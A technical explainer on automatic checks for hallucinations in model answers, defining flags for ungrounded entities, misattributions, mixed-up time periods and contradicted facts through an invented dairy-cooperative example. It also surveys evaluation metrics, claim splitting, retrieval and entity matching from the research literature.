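# Epistemic flags for generated text: checking model answers for ungrounded entities, unsupported attributions, mixed-up times and contradicted facts

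## What the four flags mark

Language models often write answers from material they are given, such as search results, company records or a long document to summarise. An answer can read smoothly and still depart from that material. Researchers usually call these departures hallucinations, and they have built automatic checks that compare answers with the source material. An epistemic flag is a mark that such a check puts on one part of an answer to show how that part lacks support in, or conflicts with, the *supplied facts*, meaning the documents, records or passages that the model or the checker received. Kelly (2025) uses "flags" in much the same way in *The Epistemic Suite*, for diagnostic marks on a model's output that leave the final judgement to a person.

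A flag can mark a name that appears nowhere in the supplied facts, a statement credited to the wrong source, a sentence that mixes up periods, or a contradiction of the facts. But good answers also change the wording of their material. Changing "1987" to "the late 1980s" is not a mistake, and a checker that flags it wastes somebody's time. A flag's usefulness therefore depends on how often it marks real errors rather than harmless paraphrases.

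### One answer about a dairy

Take an invented company. A model receives these facts:

- Harlow Dairy Cooperative: founded in 1987.
- 212 member farms own it.
- Ines Okafor was chief executive from 2019 to June 2024. Paul Reyes has held the post since.
- It had 410 employees at the end of 2022 and 365 at the end of 2025.
- Milk volume fell 8% in 2025, according to the cooperative's annual report for that year.

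Asked to describe the company, the model produces this:

> Harlow Dairy, set up in the late 1980s, is owned by a private investor and runs a plant at Brightwater. Under Ines Okafor its 365 staff handled nearly a tenth less milk in 2025, according to the agriculture ministry.

The two sentences contain four errors, several harmless rewordings and one phrase that could go either way.

| Words in the answer | Matching supplied facts | Result |
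|---|---|---|
| "Harlow Dairy" | Harlow Dairy Cooperative | Harmless short form |
| "set up in the late 1980s" | Founded in 1987 | Harmless, though less exact |
| "owned by a private investor" | 212 member farms own it | Error: contradicted fact |
| "a plant at Brightwater" | None | Error: unbound entity |
| "Under Ines Okafor its 365 staff", in 2025 | Okafor left in June 2024; the headcount is from the end of 2025 | Error: time smear |
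| "staff" | Employees | Harmless synonym |
| "nearly a tenth less milk" | Volume fell 8% | Debatable |
| "according to the agriculture ministry" | The figure comes from the annual report | Error: unsupported attribution |

Most readers of a news item would accept "nearly a tenth" as a description of 8%, but a bank deciding on a loan to the cooperative might not. Two careful people can disagree about the phrase even when they know all the facts, so another document would not settle it.

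### The four definitions and their relatives in research

The checks work on *claims*, the smallest pieces of an answer that can be true or false on their own. The first Harlow sentence contains three claims, about the date, the owner and the plant. The four flag names are working labels. Researchers have no agreed list of such errors, and the closest published categories only partly match the flags.

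An *unbound entity* is a person, body, place, product, work or event that the answer names and that cannot be tied to anything in the supplied facts. Brightwater is one, whether or not it exists. The closest published category is the "generated golem", an imaginary person whom a model places in a past event. *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Hasan Cetin, a rescuer named in a text about an earthquake in Turkey. The researchers found no evidence that he existed. Unlike a generated golem, an unbound entity can be a real person whom the supplied facts don't mention.

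An *unsupported attribution* is a claim credited to a source, speaker or event that is missing from the supplied facts or does not support the claim. Rawte and colleagues call the spoken version "virtual voice" and give the example of a quotation that Pfizer's chief executive never said. Kelly's "displaced authority" is wider and includes sources that a text erases as well as sources it gets wrong. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) offer a simple test for attributions in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. The checker puts "According to P" in front of the sentence, where P is the source, and asks whether an ordinary listener would agree. "According to the 2025 annual report, Harlow's milk volume fell 8%" passes, but the same claim credited to the ministry fails because there is no ministry statement to support it.

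The ministry also fits the definition of an unbound entity, since the supplied facts mention no ministry. The attribution flag is more useful to an editor, because it shows that the figure can stay and the credit needs to change. The attribution flag can also apply when the entity flag does not. If the answer had credited the figure to Paul Reyes, the name would match a supplied fact but the attribution would still be wrong.

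*Time smear*, or temporal conflation, covers answers that present facts from different times as true together, or a past state as current. Every part of "Under Ines Okafor its 365 staff" is in the supplied facts. Okafor ran the cooperative, but the figure of 365 employees dates from a year and a half after Okafor left. A check that looked up each name and number separately would miss the error. Rashkin and colleagues identify the cause when they refuse to treat "George Harrison was 25 years old" as a complete proposition, because without a date or an event to fix the moment, nobody can say whether it is true.

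Published names for mixed-up times vary more than those for the other errors. Rawte and colleagues call the error "time wrap" and illustrate it with a text in which Barack Obama is president during the Ukraine war. *HAD* (2025), a paper on models trained to detect hallucinations, classifies time wrap under "factual inference error". *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, uses "temporal disorientation" for a narrower idea tied to the boundary of a model's knowledge. Kelly's "temporal drift" refers to words whose meaning shifts over the years, which is a different problem.

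A *contradicted fact* is a claim that cannot be true if the supplied facts are true. The private investor is the clear example. The Okafor sentence is also one, because Reyes was in charge for the whole of 2025, but the contradiction only shows when the dates are compared. Flags can therefore overlap, and a working checker needs a rule for combining them.

The division into *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucination is older than any of these names. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) applied it to one-sentence summaries of BBC articles in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. In their sense, an intrinsic hallucination misuses material that is in the document, while an extrinsic one brings in material from elsewhere. Both categories explicitly exclude paraphrase and anything a reader can infer from the document. By these definitions, Brightwater and the ministry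 are extrinsic and the Okafor sentence is intrinsic.

The private investor is harder to classify. No investor appears in the supplied facts, so the error looks extrinsic if we go by the origin of the material. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) instead defines output as intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source can neither support nor contradict it. Under that definition the investor is intrinsic. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data, and intrinsic hallucination as anything that contradicts the input or lacks support in it. This intrinsic category could include Brightwater as well.

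These shifts matter in practice because, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns, comparing results across hallucination benchmarks partly means comparing definitions. A reader can't learn much about unbound entities from a detection rate for "extrinsic hallucinations" without knowing whose definition it uses.

### Supported, absent, contradicted

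Every flag is based on a verdict about a claim. A claim is *supported* if the supplied facts establish it, *contradicted* if they rule it out, and *absent* if they do not settle it. The scheme owes much to *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences, altered many of them, and labelled each one supported, refuted or "not enough info".

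Thorne and colleagues' guidelines include an example of the difference between a claim that is absent from a source and one that the source contradicts. The claim is "Shakira is Canadian", and Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer. Because people can hold two citizenships, the guidelines advised "not enough info" unless a sentence explicitly ruled out Canadian citizenship.

If 212 farms own the Harlow cooperative, the claim that one private investor owns it is contradicted. If the claim were only that Harlow *has* a private investor, the verdict would be "absent", because a cooperative might take outside money without giving up ownership. A list of Harlow's plants that omits Brightwater would rule that plant out only if the list were complete.

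A claim absent from the source may well be true, and how often it is depends on the model and the task. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their summaries were wrong, though one model correctly supplied 2016 as the year of a London mayoral election that the article had left undated. That rate would make absence a strong sign of error, but their summarisers were small by present standards, so the figure shouldn't be applied to current models. Unlike a contradicted claim, which needs correcting, an absent one may only need another document to support it.

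In practice, checkers confuse missing support with contradiction. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 molecular biology claims, each with one reference abstract. Its verdicts matched the labels from expert databases on 60.3% of 406 claims. With five retrieved abstracts instead, the match fell to 52.2%. In both conditions the model answered "refute" too often, because it treated a failure to find support as a refutation. A checker that does this would mark Brightwater as a contradicted fact.

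Checkers can also make the opposite mistake, withholding a verdict when the evidence is sufficient. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, examined 34 claims that their fact-checker had labelled "not enough information" when the correct answer was a definite verdict. The judging model had complete evidence for 33 of them. It declined to give a verdict on 15 of these, and on the other 18 it gave a definite verdict that the program's validation rules overturned.

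Some schemes add a fourth verdict, *conflicting*, for supplied facts that disagree with each other. Harlow would need it if a second document put the fall in milk volume at 3%. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested four LLM judges (language models prompted to give the verdict) on 150 claims that a benchmark labels as conflicting. The judges chose one side in 21.3% to 48.0% of cases, even though the prompt explained the conflicting label in detail and gave three examples of it. They chose a side about as often on claims with too little evidence.

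Other evaluations use only two verdicts. *TRUE* (2022), which standardized existing datasets, counts supported claims as consistent and both refuted and undecided claims as inconsistent. This can test whether a checker detects a problem at all, but not whether it can tell the Brightwater case from the private investor case.

### Faithful answers and correct answers

All four flags compare an answer with the supplied facts, so they bear on *faithfulness*, which is whether those facts support everything in the answer. *Factual correctness* is a separate matter of whether the answer is true of the world, regardless of what was supplied. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) bases its classification on this distinction, dividing hallucinations into faithfulness and factuality types.

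Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two criteria as formulas. Let *a* be the answer, *c* any claim in it, and *R* the reference text, which here means the supplied facts. Write *R* ⊨ *c* for "*R* establishes *c*", *R* ⊭ *c* for "*R* does not establish *c*", and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* for "*R* rules *c* out". Then:

- *a* fails on faithfulness if, for some *c* in *a*, *R* ⊭ *c*.
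- *a* fails on factual correctness if, for some *c* in *a*, either *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or *c* is specific and false.

"Specific" means a checkable detail such as a date, name or number. An answer fails on faithfulness if it makes even one claim that is absent from the source.

Now suppose that the cooperative does run a plant at Brightwater, and that the answer is "Harlow Dairy dates from 1987 and runs a plant at Brightwater." The supplied facts support the date but don't mention the plant, so the answer fails on faithfulness. It passes on factual correctness, because the claim about the plant is true and nothing contradicts it. An unbound-entity flag on Brightwater is therefore right if the checker is testing faithfulness, but a false alarm if it is testing factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues found that measured results depend strongly on which criterion the checker applies. They add that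 faithfulness is often the proper target when a model summarises a document or answers from retrieved text. They object to benchmarks that are meant to measure truth but end up measuring something else.

An answer can also be faithful to the supplied facts but false, though only if those facts are wrong. If Harlow was founded in 1978 but the record swapped two digits and gave 1987, an answer of 1987 would be faithful and false. An outdated record can cause the same problem. Okafor was a correct answer in May 2024, and a record from that month would still support it today, even though it is no longer correct.

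Another example, from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), shows a limit of the second formula. The supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001, and the model answers 1998. The answer is true but unfaithful to the text, yet it fails both formulas because the factual one counts any conflict with *R* as a failure. That is reasonable when *R* is a vetted answer key, as in the question-answering sets that Valjakka and colleagues studied. Company records and search results have not been vetted in this way, so a contradicted-fact flag on them shows that the answer and the record conflict, but not which is wrong.

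### Measuring a checker

Suppose a person goes through 100 claims and finds 20 errors. A checker then flags 25 of the same claims.

| | Real error | Sound claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The ten flags on sound claims are *false flags*, and the five errors without a flag are *misses*. *Precision* is the share of flags that mark real errors (15 of 25, or 60%). *Recall* is the share of real errors that get a flag (15 of 20, or 75%). Many studies combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.67 here. The *false-flag rate*, which most papers call the false-positive rate, is the share of sound claims that get a flag (10 of 80, or 12.5%).

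A false-flag rate of 12.5% means that the checker flags one in eight sound claims, not that seven in eight of its flags are right. In this example six in ten flags are right, and that share can be much lower when errors are rarer. Among 100 claims with only four errors, the same checker working at the same rates would catch three errors and flag 12 of the 96 sound claims, so its precision would drop to 3 in 15, or 20%.

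Error rates in real test data vary at least that much. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) pooled nine human-annotated test sets. Hallucinated words made up 3% of the text in one set of summaries and 46.6% in another. One detector, PsiloQA, reached an F1 of 0.547 on the second set and 0.072 on question answering from supplied passages, where about 4% of the words were hallucinated. Huang and Lane attributed its poor performance to over-flagging, which lowers the score only slightly when nearly every response contains an error. A precision or F1 figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common errors were in the test.

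Most checkers produce a suspicion score, and somebody has to choose the level at which a score becomes a flag. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without depending on that choice. It is the chance that a random error gets a higher score than a random sound claim. If two errors score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound claims score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the error scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an error and a sound claim, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

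Some methods have an AUROC near 0.5. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no supplied facts and rely on signs of the model's uncertainty. On GPT-5.4's answers to finance and law questions, a standard measure of disagreement among repeated answers scored 0.507, while a measure based on the probabilities the model gave to its words scored 0.721. AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so it is useful for comparing methods but does not measure what share of flags will be right. Pawar and colleagues therefore also report how many errors each method catches when its false-flag rate is capped at levels from 1% to 15%.

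The last measure, *Cohen's kappa*, is agreement corrected for chance. In the table, the checker and the person agree on 85 of 100 claims, of which 15 are errors and 70 are sound. If the checker placed its 25 flags at random, the two would still agree on 65% of claims on average: 5% where both mark an error (0.25 × 0.20) and 60% where both mark the claim as sound (0.75 × 0.80). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be, which here is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. A checker that never flagged anything would agree with the person on 80 of the 100 claims but have a kappa of zero.

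Human annotators do not reach a kappa of 1, or perfect agreement, either. Two annotators working for Valjakka and colleagues judged the same 300 answers, with a kappa of 0.808. In FEVER, where five people labelled each of 7,506 claims, a version of kappa for larger groups was 0.684. Annotators disagree over phrases like "nearly a tenth", so some of any checker's distance from a perfect score comes from the human labels.

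## Preparing the facts and splitting the answer into claims

A checker needs the supplied facts in a form that a program can search, and the answer split into claims small enough to judge. Mistakes in either step cause wrong flags. For example, if the record lacks a date, or the splitting step drops one, even a very good checker will flag sound claims and pass false ones.

### A record of the supplied facts

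A person reading the short list of facts about Harlow Dairy can infer that "Harlow Dairy" and "the cooperative" are the same body, and that a headcount is true on one day while a founding date stays true. A program needs a record that states this explicitly. Each entry holds one fact, the entity it concerns, that entity's other names (its aliases), the source, and the *validity interval*, which is the period during which the fact holds. The record also includes the date it was compiled. Suppose the Harlow record is dated 1 March 2026, and every fact without a named source came from a company profile.

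| Entity and aliases | Fact | Validity interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow Dairy Cooperative (Harlow Dairy, the cooperative) | Founded in 1987 | Permanent from 1987 | Company profile |
| Harlow Dairy Cooperative | 212 member farms own it | Start unknown; true on 1 March 2026 | Company profile |
| Ines Okafor (Okafor) | Chief executive of Harlow | 2019 to June 2024 | Company profile |
| Paul Reyes (Reyes) | Chief executive of Harlow | From June 2024; still true on 1 March 2026 | Company profile |
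| Harlow Dairy Cooperative | 410 employees | End of 2022 | Company profile |
| Harlow Dairy Cooperative | 365 employees | End of 2025 | Company profile |
| Harlow Dairy Cooperative | Milk volume down 8% | Calendar year 2025 | 2025 annual report |

The compilation date matters most for entries with no end date. This record supports the claim that Reyes was in charge in February 2026, but it can't show who is in charge in December 2026, because someone else may have taken the job by then. The record also has no start date for the ownership entry and no headcount for 2024, so claims about the owners in 2015 or the staff in 2024 are classed as absent.

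Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, built a much larger record of this kind, with 627 entries, from four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. Each entry includes its exact location in the guideline. They encoded the tables and figures by hand and checked them against the original PDF, so that a claim that contradicts one of these entries contradicts the guideline and not a copying error. Even so, 37 of the 606 flags they audited came from a mismatch between guideline versions.

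### Choosing the unit to check

A model produces text in word fragments called tokens, one at a time. A checker can judge an answer by token, name, sentence or claim, and each choice works differently on the Harlow answer.

| Unit | Can catch | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A suspect word such as "Brightwater", as the model writes it | Errors that depend on how several words combine | Very low, but needs access to the model's internals |
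| Entity | Brightwater, the agriculture ministry | The unnamed private investor; the time smear | One lookup per name |
| Sentence | An error somewhere in each sentence | Which part is wrong | Two checks |
| Atomic claim | The investor, the plant and the ministry, each separately | Errors in how claims fit together | A splitting step, then a check for every claim |

Token-level checking is the only one of these that can easily run while the model is still writing. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained small classifiers to score each token from the model's internal activations. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, their best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.71 for a method that measures disagreement among repeated answers. These classifiers are meant to detect factually incorrect names and dates,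 so they don't test whether an answer is faithful to supplied facts. Their training labels, which Claude 4 Sonnet produced using web search, were also imperfect. In a test on 904 planted errors, this labelling caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

Checking an answer claim by claim is one of the more computationally demanding methods. According to Obeso and colleagues, one sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls.

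The unit also changes the score. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, show that the same prediction can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference annotations mark characters, words, entities or sentences. Annotators also disagree about where an error starts and ends. In the Harlow answer, one person might mark "Brightwater" and another "runs a plant at Brightwater", and both would have found the error. When Belikova and Rykov scored each annotator against the majority of the others, F1 was 0.653 for shared characters but only 0.288 for identical boundaries.

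### From sentences to claims

Most checkers that work on long answers first split them into atomic claims. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) traces this approach to FActScore (Min et al., 2023). FActScore breaks a text into short sentences that each contain one piece of information, checks each sentence against a reference, and reports the share that the reference supports. One weakness is that a short answer with few claims can get a high score.

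Later methods put more work into the splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a method from Microsoft Research in which a language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence:

1. It selects what can be checked. "Harlow Dairy, an inspiring business, dates from 1987" becomes "Harlow Dairy dates from 1987", and a sentence of pure opinion drops out.
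2. It resolves ambiguity, including pronouns, so "its 365 staff" becomes "Harlow Dairy's 365 staff". If the context would not lead most readers to the same interpretation, it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts.
3. It splits the sentence into claims that make sense on their own.
4. It restores context that the sentence only implied, usually in square brackets, as in "Harlow Dairy has 365 staff [in 2025]". The brackets show a reader which words the model inferred.

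Discarding ambiguous sentences avoids some false flags, but any error in those sentences becomes a miss.

Lost context can reverse a verdict. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a podcast episode about electric vehicles features John Smith supporting government regulations. A splitter reduces this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might then find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was right. To see how often this happens, Metropolitansky and Larson compared each claim with a version that had all its context restored, searching for evidence on each separately. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the splitter and the search engine. Some of those changes may reflect different search results, but even half that rate would produce many wrong flags in a long answer.

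Splitters disagree widely about how many claims a text contains. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four of them on the same set of answers from Microsoft Copilot:

| Splitter | Claims produced | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |

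About one in nine of DnD's claims did not follow from the answer, so a checker could flag the model for something it never wrote. VeriScore left out more than two fifths of the checkable details, so a checker using its claims would miss any errors in those details. The comparison comes from Claimify's own developers, who used GPT-4o both to split the answers and to grade the results. Still, differences this large make it unsafe to compare "share of supported claims" across methods. *Molecular Facts* (2024) reports a similar spread for biographies, from 20.2 to 32.9 claims each.

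Hand checks suggest that splitters are more accurate than complete. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims and found one that misstated the answer and 13 that made no sense without their context. *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 segments, most of them minor. Small models err mainly by leaving claims out. For *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark built from peer reviews, the researchers measured F1 scores of 0.895 and 0.915 for two stronger models and 0.707 for a small one, and most of that gap came from missed claims. They still used the small model because splitting takes so many calls that the stronger ones would have been expensive.

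A different risk is that a capable splitter may correct the answer while rewriting it. If it has the information that Reyes took over in 2024, it might replace Okafor's name, removing the error before anyone checked it. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) guards against this by instructing the splitter to copy claims word for word. That rule conflicts with replacing pronouns, but a splitter can avoid the conflict by keeping the answer's own words and adding the missing context beside them in brackets like Claimify's.

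### How splitting hides a time smear

The Okafor sentence shows what can go wrong even when every claim is an accurate copy. Without its credit to the ministry, the sentence reads "Under Ines Okafor its 365 staff handled nearly a tenth less milk in 2025." A splitter in the style of FActScore might produce these claims:

- Ines Okafor led Harlow Dairy.
- Harlow Dairy has 365 staff.
- Harlow Dairy handled nearly a tenth less milk in 2025.

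The first claim matches the entry for 2019 to June 2024, and the second matches the headcount for the end of 2025. The third is the debatable rewording of 8%. No remaining claim puts Okafor and the 365 staff in the same year, so the checker finds no time smear. The splitter removed the word "under", which had wrongly joined the two facts.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, measured this weakness. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, broke each into events, and had a model retell the same events in a different order, which changed which events seemed to cause others. A checker then had to tell the true summaries from the reordered ones. FActScore had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. Methods that check whole sentences reached 0.52 to 0.57, and the best judge of the whole text, GPT-4o mini, averaged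 0.64. Today's models would probably do better at judging the whole text, but a stronger model would not help FActScore, because the claims it receives omit the order of events.

One remedy is to keep the time attached to the claim. Liu and colleagues write a simple fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and add qualifiers where the fact depends on a date, a place or a condition. The first Okafor claim then becomes:

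(Ines Okafor, led, Harlow Dairy) with time: 2025

The checker can compare that year with the interval in the fact record and detect that Okafor had already left. It can also reject only the qualifier and accept the rest of the claim, so an editor knows the date is the problem. In 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, 44% of the facts the method extracted had at least one such qualifier.

### Does splitting improve the verdicts?

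Splitting had mixed effects on accuracy in comparisons from 2026. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, kept the same checking model and changed only the splitting. On claims from FEVER, most of which already contain a single fact, accuracy was 89.8% with no splitting, 80.9% with FActScore's splitting prompt and 90.0% with their own splitter. On scientific claims from SciFact, which often bundle several facts, the corresponding figures were 54.1%, 75.4% and 79.9%.

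The large gain on SciFact starts from a weak baseline of 54.1%. Two thirds of the claims in that test were false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66%. The paper also gives two different rules, in different places, for combining the verdicts on the pieces. One is a majority vote, and the other treats the whole claim as refuted if any piece is refuted. The second rule would do well on a set with so many false claims.

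The FEVER loss is easier to explain because Tran and colleagues give examples of what FActScore's prompt leaves out. One output drops the number from "1,000 years". Another turns a report of what people "said they thought" into a plain statement of what they believed. After a change like that, a checker cannot test whether the answer credited the claim to the right source.

Splitting can be unnecessary when the model is strong and the evidence is already supplied. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-397B on short but difficult claims. Judging each claim whole gave an F1 of 86.2, while their own splitter reached 85.9 and two older ones 83.6 and 81.1. Splitting tended to fail because one rejected piece was enough to reject an otherwise sound claim. But when a long claim is checked whole, the checker may accept it on evidence for only some of its parts. The error analysis in *Distill and Align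 Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes this happening with multi-part claims that the splitter left in one piece.

Whether splitting helps also depends on the kind of error. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared judges that split the answer into claims with judges that read it whole. When wrong answers contradicted the reference, splitting was about three percentage points more accurate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash Lite, and made no significant difference for two other judges. When wrong answers left something out, reading the answer whole was about 2 to 16 points more accurate, depending on the judge and the dataset, because a list of the answer's claims can't include what is missing. The first result is more relevant here because none of the four flags concerns omissions.

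Together, these tests support splitting long sentences into claims, keeping dates and attributions attached to their claims, and then checking the original sentence as a whole. This last check adds little work and might catch an error like the Okafor one.

### Finding the passage to check against

The Harlow record is short enough to give to the checker in full. With a long document or thousands of records, a search step has to choose a few passages for each claim, and a search failure looks the same as an error in the answer. Suppose the search for "Harlow Dairy was set up in the late 1980s" returns only the two headcount entries. The checker finds nothing about the founding, so it wrongly flags as "absent" a claim that the full record supports. A model like the one in Ai and colleagues' test, which treated missing support as refutation, would label the claim contradicted.

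Splitting an answer into claims makes good search more important. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, broke rumours from Twitter into smaller claims. When they gave the model a matching passage and the correct verdict for each small claim, its F1 on the whole rumours rose from 0.564 to 0.627. This is a best case, because a checker in real use doesn't have the correct verdicts in advance. On another dataset, they repeated the same block of evidence for every small claim, and F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688. Searching with smaller questions can help find the right passages. In *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), it improved the final F1 by 3.6% over searching with the whole claim.

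A long passage can make the relevant line hard to find, while a short one can omit the heading or date that gives the line its meaning. In their audit, Masimov and colleagues compared two indexes built from their guidelines. One had 525 large passages, and the other had 1,035 smaller ones that separated the recommendations but kept each with its grade.

Oukelmoun and colleagues avoid choosing a single size. They cut the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives at most 31 passages, and compare every claim with all of them. An entailment model, trained to say whether one text implies, contradicts or leaves open another, estimates the probability of support and of contradiction for each passage. The score for a claim *c* uses the highest value of each, over all passages *k*:

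score(*c*) = max P(support | *k*, *c*) − max P(contradiction | *k*, *c*)

A score near zero usually means that no passage is relevant to the claim, and a clearly negative score suggests a contradiction. The method calls a large language model only once, to split the answer into claims. A small model with 435 million parameters does the rest, making at most 31 comparisons per claim.

The formula can fail when facts change over time. For example, a 2025 passage might support the claim "Harlow Dairy has 365 staff" with a probability of 0.95, while a 2022 passage that gives 410 employees contradicts it with a probability of 0.97. The score is then −0.02, and the method flags the whole answer even though the number is correct. Adding the year to the claim should help, as long as the passages also keep their dates.

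### When the source itself is ambiguous

Even when a search finds the right passage, ambiguous wording can lead the checker to flag a correct answer. For example, "365 employees" could mean 365 people or 365 full-time equivalents. If an answer gives 340 full-time equivalents, taken from another page of the same report, a checker that interprets "employees" as full-time equivalents will flag the correct figure. Whoever compiles the record can prevent this by adding the source's definition to the entry. If the source doesn't define the term, the entry should note this so that the checker doesn't treat one reading as established.

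A developer who built a tool that adds notes of this kind to documents has tested whether they help the models that write the answers. In December 2025 the developer wrote an artificial scientific paper about marine bioluminescence with 39 deliberate traps, including undefined terms, contradictions and ambiguous claims. One passage mentioned three success criteria without listing them, then named four methods that verification might include. A second version of the paper had notes that pointed out what was missing. Six models answered the same eight questions about each version. The right response was to admit that the paper did not settle the matter.

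Gemini 3 Flash scored 75% on the plain version and GPT-5 Mini scored 81%, and both reached 100% with the notes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 100% on both versions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 also declined to answer where it should have.

This is thin evidence for the tool. Its own developer designed the test, and the 25-point gap amounts to two answers out of eight. The notes also nearly supplied the answers, since one stated that the document did not list the criteria. The developer reports a simpler fix as well: when told to abstain if uncertain, both weaker models handled the question about the three criteria correctly without any notes. That instruction helps only the model that receives it, while the checker can also use a note in the fact record.

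## Detecting named things with no grounding

Once the supplied facts are in a record with aliases, a program can look for unbound entities with little help from a language model. It lists the names in the answer, searches the record for each one and flags those it can't find. But a literal search flags some valid names because the record lists those things only under other names, and it passes some wrong ones because different things can share a name.

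### From a name to a flag

The check runs in this order:

1. Extract the mentions. A named-entity recogniser, which is a program that finds names in text and labels them as people, organisations, places and so on, goes through the answer. On the Harlow answer it should return "Harlow Dairy", "Brightwater" and "Ines Okafor". It might overlook "the agriculture ministry", which has no capital letters, so some checkers collect noun phrases as well.
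2. Normalise them. The program converts each mention to lower case and strips punctuation, articles and titles, so that "the Harlow Dairy" and "Harlow Dairy" become the same string.
3. Resolve aliases and pronouns. The record's alias column turns "Harlow Dairy" into Harlow Dairy Cooperative, and "its" in "its 365 staff" should point back to the company.
4. Match exactly, then loosely. If the exact name isn't in the record, the program looks for a close spelling, so that "Ines Okafor" still matches an entry for "Inés Okafor".
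5. Link the remaining names to a knowledge base such as Wikidata, but only if the check allows outside knowledge. A test of faithfulness does not.
6. Flag whatever is left.

Each step can go wrong, including matching pronouns to names. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) links a pronoun to the most recent name before it. In "Under Ines Okafor its 365 staff", that rule would link "its" to Okafor instead of the company.

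### Entity precision

Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, turned name matching into a score for a whole text:

entity precision = N(*h* ∩ *s*) / N(*h*)

Here N(*h*) is the number of named entities in the generated text *h*, and N(*h* ∩ *s*) is the number of those that also occur in the source *s*. Despite its name, the score describes the answer, not the checker. A low value means the answer names many things the source doesn't mention.

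The Harlow answer contains four names. Its score depends on whether the checker knows that "Harlow Dairy" is short for the cooperative's full name.

| Name in the answer | Whole names only | Aliases resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Harlow Dairy | No match | Match |
| Brightwater | No match | No match |
| Ines Okafor | Match | Match |
| The agriculture ministry | No match | No match |
| Entity precision | 1/4 = 0.25 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

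Without the alias, the checker flags three names and one of the flags is false. With it, both remaining flags are right.

Nan and colleagues' own rule is looser and needs no alias table. It accepts a name if any word or run of words from it occurs in the source, ignoring capitals and words like "the". "Obama" therefore matches "Barack Obama", and "Harlow Dairy" matches the cooperative, which gives 2/4 again. But it would also accept "Paul Okafor", an imaginary person with one chief executive's first name and the other's surname. Looser matching reduces false flags but misses more ungrounded names. Nan and colleagues checked ten summaries by hand and found no mistakes in the extraction or the matching, though ten is too few to show how often the rule accepts a blended name. They left out dates, times and numbers because these can take so many forms.

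In their scores for summaries written by people, from the test portions of three news datasets, entity precision was 96.6% for CNN/DailyMail, 90.5% for Newsroom and only 79.3% for XSUM. An XSUM summary is often the opening sentence of a news article, and its "source" is the rest of the article, which may not repeat the names. A check against the source would flag about a fifth of the names in the XSUM summaries. Those flags would be correct about faithfulness to the source, but they would be poor evidence that the journalists had made anything up.

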